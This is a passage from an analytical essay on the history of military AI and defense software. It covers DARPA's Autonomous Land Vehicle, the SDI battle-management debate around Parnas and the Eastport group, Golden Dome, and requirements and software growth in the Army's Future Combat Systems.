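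The software had to find the road in each camera image. An early program reduced the red, green and blue values of each point to two numbers, then separated road colors from all others with a straight line. It was fast, but engineers had to adjust it by hand for different roads and conditions. In 1987 they replaced it with a statistical classifier, which assigned each point to the more probable category. After locating the road, the software calculated a path and sent steering commands.

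A separate program searched the laser data for obstacles. It assumed the ground was flat and treated any cluster of points above a certain height as an obstacle. This worked on level roads, but in open country the ground was often higher or lower than the program assumed, and a bush the vehicle could have pushed through produced the same kind of cluster as a rock.

The table compares DARPA's goals with the speeds reported by Roland and by the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

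| Year | Road goal (km/h) | Road result (km/h) | Off-road goal (km/h) | Off-road result (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10 | 3 over 1 km in May; 10 on a straight in November | None | None |
| 1986 | Rising toward 80 | 10 over 4 km | None | None |
| 1987 | 20 | 14 on average, 20 at most | 5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| 1989 | Rising toward 80 | Program already cancelled | 10 | Program already cancelled |
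| 1990 | 80 | Program already cancelled | None | None |

By these figures the vehicle was roughly on schedule when DARPA stopped it, but the conditions were lenient. In the May 1985 demonstration, DARPA let the vehicle drive blind for up to a quarter of the course. It covered 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds and was guided by its camera for 870 m. In November it passed a harder test, which included a sharp curve and did not allow driving blind, though it often behaved erratically. Off-road, it completed about three-quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, so meeting the 1989 goal would have meant matching a human driver on that ground.

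The engineers found that performance changed from month to month and even from one test to the next. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked in by heavy vehicles caused errors, as did the low fall sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road surface. Researchers at the University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following programs. One assumed flat ground, and another could handle hills but failed on curves. A third could handle both but ran too slowly on the onboard computers. In the two months before a demonstration in June 1986, Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the entire track, but all were on one road in one season.

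DARPA gave up the speed goals after a review in November 1987 and cancelled the program in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

### How far ahead the vehicle could see

Even with much better software, the ALV could not have driven safely at 80 km/h using its laser scanner. A vehicle travels some distance before it starts to brake, and more while it slows down. If v is its speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the total distance is

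d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose the vehicle needs 1 second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, then slows at 5 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. With 20 m of range, the equation becomes 20 = v + v²/10, which gives v = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. At any higher speed, the vehicle would hit an obstacle first detected at the limit of its range.

| Speed (km/h) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9 |
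| 36 | 20 |
| 60 | 44 |
| 80 | 72 |

A faster computer would have helped only a little. With no delay at all, the limit rises to 51 km/h, because the vehicle still needs room to brake. DARPA's plan gave detailed estimates of computing power, but by this calculation the 1990 goal depended at least as much on a sensor with more than three times the range. (A vehicle can sometimes steer around an obstacle instead of stopping, but it must then know that the ground to the side is clear.)

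In practice the limits were tighter, because small objects are harder to detect than large ones. The Demo II program, which followed from 1992 to 1998, used pairs of cameras to judge distance. Its system could detect an obstacle 20 cm high from about 6 m away. The formula would allow 15 km/h at that distance, but the engineers gave a speed of about 5 km/h. For obstacles 40 cm high, which the system detected at 10 m, they gave 13 km/h, compared with 22 km/h from the formula. Soft ground, slow processing and a margin for error could all account for the difference.

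### Choosing obstacles the vehicle could detect

A reported speed therefore means little without the size of the obstacles. The ALV could reliably detect only obstacles at least 60 to 90 cm high. The National Research Council found that the program's staff chose cross-country routes free of obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect. It found that Demo II and its successor, Demo III, also used obstacles selected to be detectable. In one set of Demo II experiments, the vehicle could drive at about 32 km/h on a course where the only obstacles were foam rocks 1.5 m high.

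The National Research Council concluded that the published speeds applied only to those scenarios under controlled conditions, and that researchers had yet to do most of the experiments in unknown terrain. Kelly served on the council's committee, which makes the finding more credible because he had little reason to play down his own program's results.

There were good reasons to choose the obstacles, since an eight-ton robot that fails to detect a ditch can injure the people testing it, and researchers usually start with easy cases. The routes also followed plausible military missions. But such a test measures how fast a vehicle can drive when it can detect everything in its way. It does not estimate how often the vehicle would meet something it could not detect, such as a soldier lying in the grass. A commander would need that estimate before sending the vehicle near troops.

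The people who planned the next step did not always repeat the warning. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2000) reported that Demo III vehicles had driven in a group at up to 16 km/h, and that the next target was 32 km/h and the final goal 64 km/h. Their sensors had a range of about 70 m, which by the formula is enough for 64 km/h if they can detect the obstacle at that distance. The federal standards agency NIST wrote that, with the success of Demo III, "it is now possible to envision" using such vehicles in tactical situations. The Army planned to include them in Future Combat Systems, where the expected capability became a requirement.

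### The pilot's associate and naval battle management

The Air Force welcomed the pilot's associate and managed most of the work itself. DARPA had described the system only vaguely, and the Air Force also kept the contract loose. An Air Force scientist recalled the statement of work as "an almost philosophical document" that left the goals to be discovered. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, began building versions in 1986.

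In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version of the Pilot's Associate in a cockpit simulator. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The engineers expected faster computers to solve that problem, but other difficulties had less to do with speed. The associate combined several expert systems, each with its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed devised a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do, to make the advice consistent. The software still could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers and predict where they would put the aircraft.

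The project ended around 1991 without producing a system for ordinary cockpits. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and program manager for the project, wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology". They also reported a lack of techniques for verifying and validating expert systems. DARPA had planned to compare pilots' combat performance with and without the associate on instrumented ranges, which would have been a good operational test but required a working system.

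Naval battle management was the most successful of the three. DARPA and the Navy set up a test system at Pearl Harbor, in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operations center. It received the same data as the headquarters but had no connection to real operations, so an error could do no harm. Experienced officers used it and told the developers what to change. By 1987 its first expert system, which tracked ships' readiness and helped assign them to missions, could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours.

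The Navy set the requirements for this system, whereas for the vehicle DARPA had guessed what a user might want. The testers also had real data from the start. These advantages probably mattered, but the task was also easier. A list of ships is already in a form a computer can use, and a staff officer can check a proposed assignment before anyone acts on it. The tool the Navy used in 1987 was also much narrower than the one DARPA had imagined, which was supposed to infer the enemy's plans and revise its own rules after each phase of a battle.

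A related system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* was less convenient to develop because many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance and could not see the Navy's data. They built each version with invented data and waited to hear how it had worked. The Navy found the system useful, although it could not keep up with events in real time.

### The objections of computer scientists

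Researchers inside the program complained that demonstrations were crowding out research. Chuck Thorpe, who led Carnegie Mellon's work on road following, feared that DARPA's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". The demand for speed left little time for problems best studied slowly, such as how to divide an image into separate objects. Takeo Kanade, also at Carnegie Mellon, took part in the 1987 review and called the vehicle program "too much demo-driven". He said that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to combine for the next demonstration. Carnegie Mellon was building its own vehicle, Navlab, and stood to gain if money moved away from the ALV. Roland nevertheless reached much the same conclusion, that the ALV had stifled new technology instead of advancing it.

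Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an outside group, objected to the program's purpose. Three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman (the sociologist who later wrote about military imaginaries), published an assessment in 1984. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, can act wrongly in situations nobody anticipated, and that armed forces should not rely on them for decisions with potentially devastating results. Their concerns included missile defense, for which DARPA expected "almost complete reliance" on automation.

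DARPA concluded from failures like the radar's that the software needed more intelligence, while its critics expected more intelligent software to have blind spots of its own. The ALV's trouble with pebbles and low sun supports the critics on this point. DARPA was right that readable rules can make repairs quicker, but someone still has to notice the failure first, and in some uses the first failure may be a disaster.

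### The case for the program

Defenders of Strategic Computing judge it by the technology it left behind. The Good Science Project argues that the program taught researchers what real users needed and helped produce better computers, speech recognition and language software. Roland reports a claim that one later product, a logistics planning tool called DART, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the program's spending on AI, but he gives no calculation to support it.

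Speech recognition is the strongest example of using applications to set research goals, and the approach seems to have worked well there. DARPA set its speech goals with cockpits and naval headquarters in mind, and specified the number of words, the noise level and whether the system had to understand unfamiliar speakers. Researchers could measure progress toward these goals in a laboratory, without a public demonstration. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy, a year before a similar goal was due.

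Funding shortfalls also make the program harder to judge. DARPA had planned to spend $95 million in fiscal 1985 and $150 million in fiscal 1986, but it spent about $68 million in 1985 and had about $104 million available in 1986. Budget cuts delayed the new computers that the applications were supposed to use, and some insiders blame the cuts for the program's failure to achieve more. With full funding the ALV might have lasted longer, but money alone would not have extended the range of its existing scanner.

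### Which of the 1983 goals has AI met?

Engineers have since met many of DARPA's goals, some early and others decades late.

| Goal | Due | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary | 1988 | 1987 |
| Recognize sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker | 1992 | By the end of the program in 1993 |
| Drive off-road at 10 km/h | 1989 | 1990s on grass with large obstacles; 2005 on a long desert course |
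| Drive on roads at 80 km/h | 1990 | By 1989 for steering alone; 2020s in traffic with no driver |
| Discuss a plan with the user in ordinary language | 1990 | By 1993 in narrow fields; from 2022 on most subjects |
| A trillion operations a second on less than a kilowatt | No fixed year | 2008 |

The desert result comes from a DARPA race in which Stanford University's vehicle covered 212 km at an average of about 31 km/h, following a route the organizers had supplied. An ordinary video game graphics card that used about 110 watts met the computing goal.

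A German team was the first to steer at the speed DARPA wanted. The Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn in a program that ended in 1989, according to the National Research Council. Its software tracked simple features such as road edges, and shadows or puddles could confuse it. Carnegie Mellon passed 80 km/h in 1991 with a method that DARPA had largely overlooked in 1983. Its program, ALVINN, used a small neural network that learned to steer by observing a human driver, and it occasionally reached 112 km/h. Both systems followed roads but did not detect obstacles, so neither solved the problem of stopping distance. ALVINN's training also limited it. During Demo II, a network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after somebody cut the grass and it turned brown.

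DARPA's final goal for vision was a system that could "perform reconnaissance in a dynamically changing environment" by 1992. The goal did not specify the terrain, the targets or an acceptable error rate, so no one can say when, or whether, it was met. A drone that recognizes tanks on an open road might meet it, or no existing machine might, depending on which changes in the environment count.

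## Can a system be tested for a war that has never been fought?

In March 1983, seven months before DARPA published its plan for military AI, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to build a shield of satellites and ground-based rockets that would destroy Soviet warheads in flight. Computers would have to run most of the battle, because people could not react fast enough. Engineers could test individual sensors and rockets, but only a nuclear war would show whether the whole shield worked.

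A long-range missile burns for a few minutes after launch, when it is hot, bright and easy to find. It then releases a "bus", which sends about ten warheads on separate paths and can scatter decoys among them. Warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead until both reach the atmosphere. The defenders may then have as little as 40 seconds left. SDI's planners wanted weapons for every stage of this flight, and "battle management" software to track the objects, pick out the warheads, assign weapons to them and check for hits.

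### Why Parnas resigned

The best-known criticism came from David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from the Pentagon's panel on battle management in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could build software for SDI that deserved the country's trust. Parnas had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons research.

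Parnas started by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a beam only slightly more, but a tiny change in the input can make a program follow a different path. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error, repairing the faults they find in testing and then the ones users find. Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam and programmers who flew to Navy ships by helicopter.

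In his view, SDI would make this process impossible, partly because the programmers would not know enough about their targets. Assumptions about what the enemy will send determine how weapon-aiming software recognizes a target, how often it takes a measurement and what it filters out as noise. The Soviet Union could design its decoys in secret and change some of their features on the day of the attack. It could also jam radio links and destroy satellites, so nobody could predict which computers would still be working or how many objects each would have to track.

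No one could run a realistic test either. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software leads to extensive trials on the ground and then in flight, in conditions close to battle, and faults still turn up in combat. The United States could not stage a Soviet attack with thousands of warheads. A real attack would be over before anyone could diagnose a fault, correct the program and send out a new version.

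Parnas also considered ways around these problems. Engineers can write software that keeps working when parts of a system fail, but he had seen this succeed only where failures were rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience, and where the system had spare capacity and could tolerate late answers. An enemy attack would meet none of these conditions. He expected no help from the expert systems that DARPA favored, because their rules tended to be incomplete and inconsistent. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, since programmers would need such an expert's rules to copy.

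He concluded that the shield might work, but Americans would have no good reason to believe it would, so nuclear missiles would remain a threat.

### The Eastport reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, thought the software was feasible. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) nevertheless accepts much of his argument, including the point that "short of a war, there can never be a full-scale test". The group also expected any program of this size to contain errors, and it rejected the contractors' designs. The contractors had treated battle management as an add-on worth less than 5% of the total cost, and the group judged that their designs required software too complex to test adequately.

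The group proposed a different kind of shield, in which satellites would form small "battle groups", each able to find and attack targets using its own data. If the groups rarely depend on one another, testers can examine them one at a time and add up the results. American planners already reasoned this way about their nuclear missiles. If one type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expected about 80% of the force to do so, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

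Because each satellite chooses its own targets, two may shoot at the same missile and ignore another. In preliminary simulations of the first few minutes of an attack, independent satellites needed only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The group thought simpler software was well worth the extra weapons. It also wanted "in-line" tests, in which satellites already in orbit would respond to simulated attacks, and several separate simulations that engineers could check against one another.

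The proposal would remove many faults that arise when thousands of parts interact, but it is less convincing for the later stages of an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study Congress ordered from its own technical advisers, shows how valuable coordination can be with an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets such as missile silos. One warhead is aimed at each of 500 silos and three at each of the rest, and the defenders have 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If they choose warheads at random, about 312 silos survive. If computers work out where every warhead is going and protect the most lightly attacked silos first, 666 survive.

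Decoys can undo this advantage. If nine decoys travel with each warhead and no sensor can tell them apart, the defenders need ten interceptors to protect a silo from a single warhead, so 1,000 interceptors save only 100 silos. The Eastport group conceded that engineers would find it difficult to test this kind of coordination directly and would have to rely on simulation.

The battle groups might also have been less independent than they appeared. The Eastport group expected different manufacturers to make different mistakes, but an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson cast doubt on this. Twenty-seven programmers separately wrote software for the same simplified missile-defense problem, and in a million tests their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Rival companies working on SDI would all have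 used the same intelligence about Soviet decoys, so a single wrong assumption could have defeated every battle group.

### The 1988 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment had people from both sides on its advisory panel, including Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group. It found a "significant probability" that the shield would suffer a catastrophic failure in its first real battle. It defined "catastrophic" as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary, and "significant" as only large enough to take seriously. It didn't put a number on the probability because engineers had no accepted way to measure how dependable such software was. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail, which is a stronger claim.

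The assessment relied heavily on the history of large software systems. The long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and modification. Safeguard, an earlier American missile defense, was a more encouraging example. Tests of a prototype showed that its designers had prepared for the wrong set of faults, and they fixed this within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10% of the code. But the tests involved one or two missiles at a time, and the designers had time to act on the results.

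The Office of Technology Assessment was skeptical about simulation as a substitute. It could not see how anyone would collect real data on mass launches, the effects of nuclear explosions on sensors, or the countermeasures the Soviet Union would choose. It also found that SDI had spent very little on designing and testing decoys, although American engineers could have built some and flown them against their own sensors.

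SDI officials replied that they could test the system adequately and that the country had deployed Minuteman nuclear missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, also disputed the assessment in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* and argued for decentralized control.

The best argument for going ahead was that the shield might be useful even if nobody could trust it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Soviet planners could not be certain the shield would fail, which might make them less willing to attack. The office thought the risk of a software failure might be acceptable in a limited first version, but it warned against basing a major change in nuclear strategy on a system in which the country had little confidence.

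### Which of Parnas's premises hold?

The government ended SDI in 1993 without deploying a shield, so no battle ever settled the dispute. His premises can still be judged separately.

| Premise | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Defenders cannot know the enemy's decoys and tactics in advance | Mostly. The physics of missiles is well known, but the enemy chooses the decoys |
| Nobody can run a realistic full-scale test | Yes for a massive attack, no for an attack by one or two missiles |
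| Programmers cannot repair faults during the battle | Yes for a single short attack, no for a war with many small ones |
| Mathematical proofs work only for very small programs | No longer |
| AI cannot help, because it copies rules from experts | True of many programs in 1985, but not of systems that learn from data |

The conclusion therefore depends on what a government requires of the shield. Reagan wanted to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which requires near-certainty that the shield will stop a massive attack, and the first three premises are strong for that goal. The Eastport group had the more modest goal of leaving Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. Parnas's argument is much weaker against a shield of that kind, or against one designed to stop a few missiles from a small country.

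### What a proof leaves out

Mathematics seems to offer a way around the lack of tests, because computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program will meet its specification for every possible input. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied to Parnas that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a critic of DARPA's 1983 plan, thought such a proof would still leave the main danger in place. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with an incident at the American early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland. On October 5, 1960, the system indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the threat did not believe it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The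 moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not expected. The engineers' first attempt to override the error failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

Smith explained the problem by distinguishing a program from the model behind it and from the world. A model is a simplified picture that omits some things. Traffic lights often work from a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so they can leave a cyclist waiting. Programmers write specifications in terms of such a model. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that either fits the world. If the model of the sky at Thule had no moon in it, a programmer could have proved the software correct and the moon would still have set off the alarm.

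The specification can also fail to express what its author wants. In one of Smith's examples, a program has to find two numbers whose product is 14. Its user expects 2 and 7, but the program answers 1 and 14, which also meets the specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call proofs that a program meets its specification proofs of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. In the usual terms, these proofs are a very strong form of verification but not validation. Smith made the same criticism of simulations, which also test a program only against a model.

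The computer scientist Peter Ladkin considers Smith's conclusion about verification "drastic". It probably goes too far for purely mathematical tasks. A specification for finding the largest number that divides both 12 and 18 can include everything that matters. But a missile defense has to deal with weather, damaged equipment and a hostile government, and no specification can list everything that these might do. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. If she is right, even a perfect proof that software meets its requirements would prevent only a small share of these accidents.

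At Thule, the error had no serious consequences because people had knowledge that the software lacked. Officials needed the same kind of judgment later, when an operator loaded a training tape and the warning system briefly treated a simulated attack as real. Borning (1987) reports that the North American warning center mistakenly indicated incoming missiles on several occasions. Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down, so that people have time to think. SDI's weapons would have had to act within minutes of a launch, which would have left little time for human judgment.

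### How much a test resembles a war

Physical tests also depend on assumptions about what a war will be like. *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines this problem in nuclear missile guidance. The Air Force tested its missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, they would have flown north over the Arctic from silos in the middle of the country. Anyone who uses the test results to predict accuracy in war has to judge that the two flights are alike in every way that affects accuracy.

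Critics argued that differences in gravity along the northern route might push the missiles off course. The engineers answered that they had measured gravity and corrected for it. More test flights to Kwajalein could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether those flights were a good substitute for a wartime flight along the northern route.

MacKenzie's point weakens SDI officials' comparison with Minuteman, since confidence in Minuteman also rested partly on judgment. But some judgments have better support than others. Engineers understand gravity well, and it does not change in response to their tests, while an enemy who designs decoys will look for whatever the defender's tests left out.

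### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a new national missile defense, now called Golden Dome. The order covers ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and other aerial attacks, including those by countries as powerful as the United States. It also calls for many interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 Trump said the shield would be ready in about three years, cost $175 billion and stop very nearly 100% of missiles. He said it would complete the job Reagan had started.

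In its largest contract for the work, which has a ceiling of $151 billion, the Missile Defense Agency asks companies to use AI and machine learning where they can. AI could combine data from many sensors, separate warheads from decoys and suggest which interceptors to fire. Machine learning partly answers Parnas's question about missing experts, because a program can find patterns that no person has noticed, but it needs examples to learn from. American sensors can record Russian and Chinese missile tests, but those countries decide what to reveal in them and may save their best decoys for a war. A program trained on simulated decoys learns its engineers' guesses about the enemy.

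Engineers have demonstrated much more than they had in 1985. The Navy destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile in 2020, and its ships shot down Iranian ballistic missiles in 2024. The existing national system, with interceptors in Alaska and California, had hit its target in 12 of 21 intercept tests by the end of 2023. The Pentagon's independent test office judged that it could stop a small number of long-range missiles that use simple countermeasures. Through 2025, nobody had publicly demonstrated an orbiting interceptor that could destroy a missile during launch.

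A success rate of 12 in 21 is about 57%, although with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 78%. Defenders can fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has a 43% chance of missing and the misses are independent, the chance that four all miss is

0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 0.03

The defense would then stop about 97% of warheads. But if all four interceptors miss because they mistake the same decoy for the warhead, firing four is no better than firing one. The tests provide little evidence about this because the crew fired a single interceptor in nearly every trial. The 97% figure therefore depends on the same assumption of independence as the Eastport plan.

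In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a force able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. The cost is high mainly because satellites keep moving. The Eastport group calculated that a weapon with a range of 2,000 km covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface, so a country needs about 40 in orbit for every one within reach of a given launch site. Rockets have since become much cheaper, but this geometry has not changed. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that a defense against ten North Korean missiles launched together would need about 16,000 interceptors.

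Defense against a small attack is much easier to test than defense against a large one. The United States can launch one or two target missiles with realistic decoys and let the entire defense respond, which comes close to a full-scale test of a North Korean attack. It cannot do this for a Russian attack. Testing could therefore justify confidence in the equipment against North Korea, but very little confidence in the same equipment against Russia.

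### Better proofs and better simulations

Parnas wrote that every proof he had seen covered a program of well under 500 lines. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof for the roughly 8,700-line core of an operating system, and AI has since made long proofs much easier to produce. Such proofs could be valuable in a missile defense by showing, for example, that the software never fires without a valid authorization code, or that two computers never stop working because each is waiting for the other. These rules are about the program itself, so the model used in the proof leaves out much less that matters.

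Buyers need to know exactly which parts of a design a proof covers. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes VIPER, a microchip that British defense researchers designed with a formal specification and a mathematical proof because they feared hidden faults. A company that had invested in the chip later sued the Ministry of Defence, complaining that the proof covered less of the design than the ministry had claimed.

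For decoys, simulation is more useful than proof. Engineers can now simulate millions of attacks with different decoys, failures and tactics, and use AI to search for attacks that defeat the shield. A separate team could also build real decoys and keep the designs secret from the developers until a flight test. These methods might well have revealed a problem like the rising moon before it caused an alarm. They cover more possibilities, but those possibilities still come from people on one side trying to imagine what the other side will do.

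Repeated use in war tests what a system's designers imagined against a real enemy. Israel's Iron Dome, which gave Trump's order its original name, has intercepted thousands of rockets since 2011, and its engineers have improved the software between attacks. A rocket that gets through can kill people, but engineers can also learn from it before the next attack. After a full-scale nuclear attack, there might be no engineers left to learn from the first failure.

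## What happens when requirements are fixed before the technology exists?

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was a US Army program to build a family of crewed vehicles, robots, drones, sensors and missiles, all linked by a wireless network. The Army began developing it in May 2003, with Boeing as its main contractor. Unlike a shield against nuclear attack, new army vehicles can be tested in peacetime, but the Army planned to settle most of the FCS designs first and hold the most important tests years later. The Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009, before any brigade had received the full set of equipment.

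The Army's heavy units could win battles but took too long to arrive, while its light units arrived quickly but lacked firepower. *What Happened to FCS?* (Bradford, 2011) dates the effort to fix this from October 1999, when General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set out to build a force with the strengths of both. An Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, but the Army wanted vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough to fly on a C-130, a medium-sized transport plane. It hoped to equip the first units in 2010.

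A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry a tank's armor, so the Army proposed to protect its crews with information. Sensors and drones would find the enemy, the network would send the location to every vehicle almost at once, and the Americans would fire before anyone could fire at them. The Army wanted to "replace mass with superior information", as GAO put it in 2006. The rest of the program depended on this imagined capability.

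### From wargames to 51,944 requirements

In 2010 the Army asked the research organization RAND to find out what had gone wrong with Future Combat Systems (FCS). RAND's history, *Lessons from the Army Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), begins with the wargames that preceded FCS. The Army had intended them to reveal problems with the new way of fighting, but officials came to treat them as evidence that it worked. A game can't provide that evidence if its designers assumed the technology would work. For example, if the rules let a drone find every tank within 10 km, the players learn what an army could do with such a drone, but not whether anyone can build it.

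The same assumption then entered the Army's concept of operations. One of the "key assumptions" in all four official versions was that developers would "be able to deliver required technologies".

Shinseki's office also wanted to send a combat-ready brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. RAND found no analysis to support that figure. A former program official recalled an Army experiment in which sending vehicles of the right size from Washington state to Afghanistan was significantly faster by sea than by air. The planners dropped the 96-hour goal in December 2005 but kept the requirement that the vehicles fit in a C-130. By 2008 the vehicles were too heavy for the plane, and the Army was looking for a way to change the requirement.

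Some officials later said they had never taken the requirement literally. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the program from 2001 to 2003, called it a "stretch goal" meant to keep the weight down. There is a reasonable case for such goals. General Peter Schoomaker, Shinseki's successor, argued in 2005 that vehicles designed to the C-130's limits could cross more bridges and need fewer supplies, and that the larger C-17 could carry three of them. Engineers who miss an extreme target might also achieve more than if they had been given an easy one.

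In a specification, a requirement looks the same as a motivational target, which one engineer on the program called a "desirement". RAND concluded that by fixing the weight so early, the Army put ease of transport above everything else before it understood how much protection it would have to give up.

By 2008 the Army had turned 544 user requirements into 11,697 for the brigade and 51,944 for individual systems, or about 95 system requirements for each user requirement, according to GAO. The Army had earlier expected about 90,000 system requirements. Seven of the original 544 were designated key performance parameters, and three of those concerned the network.

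The Army's branches wrote narrow requirements for their own equipment, all of them mandatory and none clearly ranked above the others, while the requirements for the brigade stayed vague. This made it hard for engineers to accept a slower robot or a weaker sensor, even if the brigade as a whole would still have worked. RAND also found that many requirements in the first version had no minimum value, because their writers did not understand the technology well enough to choose one. More than two years into development, engineers were still designing to requirements that kept changing in major ways.

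iRobot was developing a small scouting robot that weighed less than 30 pounds (14 kg), but the requirements said it had to carry a fire extinguisher and survive a direct lightning strike. GAO found that the Army and Boeing had overlooked the difference between this robot and the program's other ground robots, one of which weighed two and a half tons. The robot also had to run for six hours between battery changes at temperatures from −25 to 120 degrees Fahrenheit (−32 to 49°C). In 2009 GAO reported that it lasted at most 5.4 hours, even at its ideal temperature, although the Army had already moved it into detailed design.

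### How many technologies were ready?

The Army kept a list of "critical technologies" that FCS could not do without, including radios, lightweight armor and software for recognizing targets. It rated each one by technology readiness level. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 (a full-scale prototype) before development began, but accepted level 6. In 2006 GAO reported that none of 49 critical technologies had met the preferred standard at the start. GAO later published a longer series, using the Army's own ratings:

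| Date | Level 7 or higher | Level 6 | Level 5 or lower | Share at level 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of program, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 19% |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 76% |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 73% |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 91% |

The total fell from 52 to 44 partly because the Army took some technologies off the list. The program made good progress toward level 6, though the Army had originally expected every technology to reach that level by 2006. Only three technologies reached level 7 in the first six years. The Army expected six to be at level 7 by 2011 and all 44 by 2013, which would have meant bringing 38 technologies to that level in two years.

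Some of the ratings were also doubtful. GAO pointed out that the Army made the 2006 assessment without the independent review it had used the year before. The Army put the active protection system, which shoots down incoming rockets and missiles, at level 6 based on a design it then decided not to use, and had to lower the rating to 5. It also put a new family of radios at level 6, although the office developing them said that three of their component technologies were not ready. In January 2009, outside reviewers had yet to confirm the rating for 13 of the 37 technologies at level 6.

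Several technologies that FCS needed to see the enemy first were among the slowest to mature. Target recognition software was at level 5 in 2003 and still at level 5 in GAO's 2008 audit. Software for combining data from many sensors had risen from 4 to 5, and the methods for getting urgent messages through a crowded network had not advanced. GAO attributed this to the unpredictability of discovery rather than to the engineers, and said armies should therefore finish developing a technology before designing a weapon around it.

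### How the software grew to 95.1 million lines

Software was supposed to control about 95% of FCS's functions. In 2008 GAO reported that the expected amount of software had nearly tripled and was about four times as much as in the next-largest defense program.

| Estimate, in millions of lines | May 2003 | January 2006 | August 2007 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code | 33.7 | 63.8 | 95.1 | 182% |
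| Code adjusted for reuse | 12.8 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 53% |

The Army thought the larger figure was misleading. Its spokesman, Paul Mehney, said the increase came mostly from a decision to use Linux, an existing commercial operating system, according to Nextgov's *GAO: Software design could hinder Future Combat System* (2008). He preferred the adjusted count, which converts reused and adapted code into the equivalent amount of new code.

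The Army was largely right on this point. Between 2006 and 2007 the total grew by 31.3 million lines but the adjusted count grew by only 2.5 million, so most of the added code was software that others had already written and used. But the adjusted count had risen by more than half since 2003. By the Army's preferred measure, the first two of five planned installments were also 6% and 17% larger than estimated. An independent study for the Pentagon expected unplanned software work to add at least $3 billion to the cost.

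GAO also interviewed the developers of five of the 52 major software packages. All five had received poorly defined requirements and found others missing, and four had received some late. Four had postponed or dropped functions to stay on schedule. GAO picked packages important to the network, so the other 47 may have had fewer problems, but delays in these five could easily spread. When Boeing's team delivered one version of the shared software late and incomplete, it held up other developers who had counted on the missing parts.

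The Army planned to start writing requirements for each installment before it had finished testing the previous one. In practice, the requirements kept changing while programmers were already designing and writing code, and the extra work left less time for testing at the end.

### Simulation in place of demonstration

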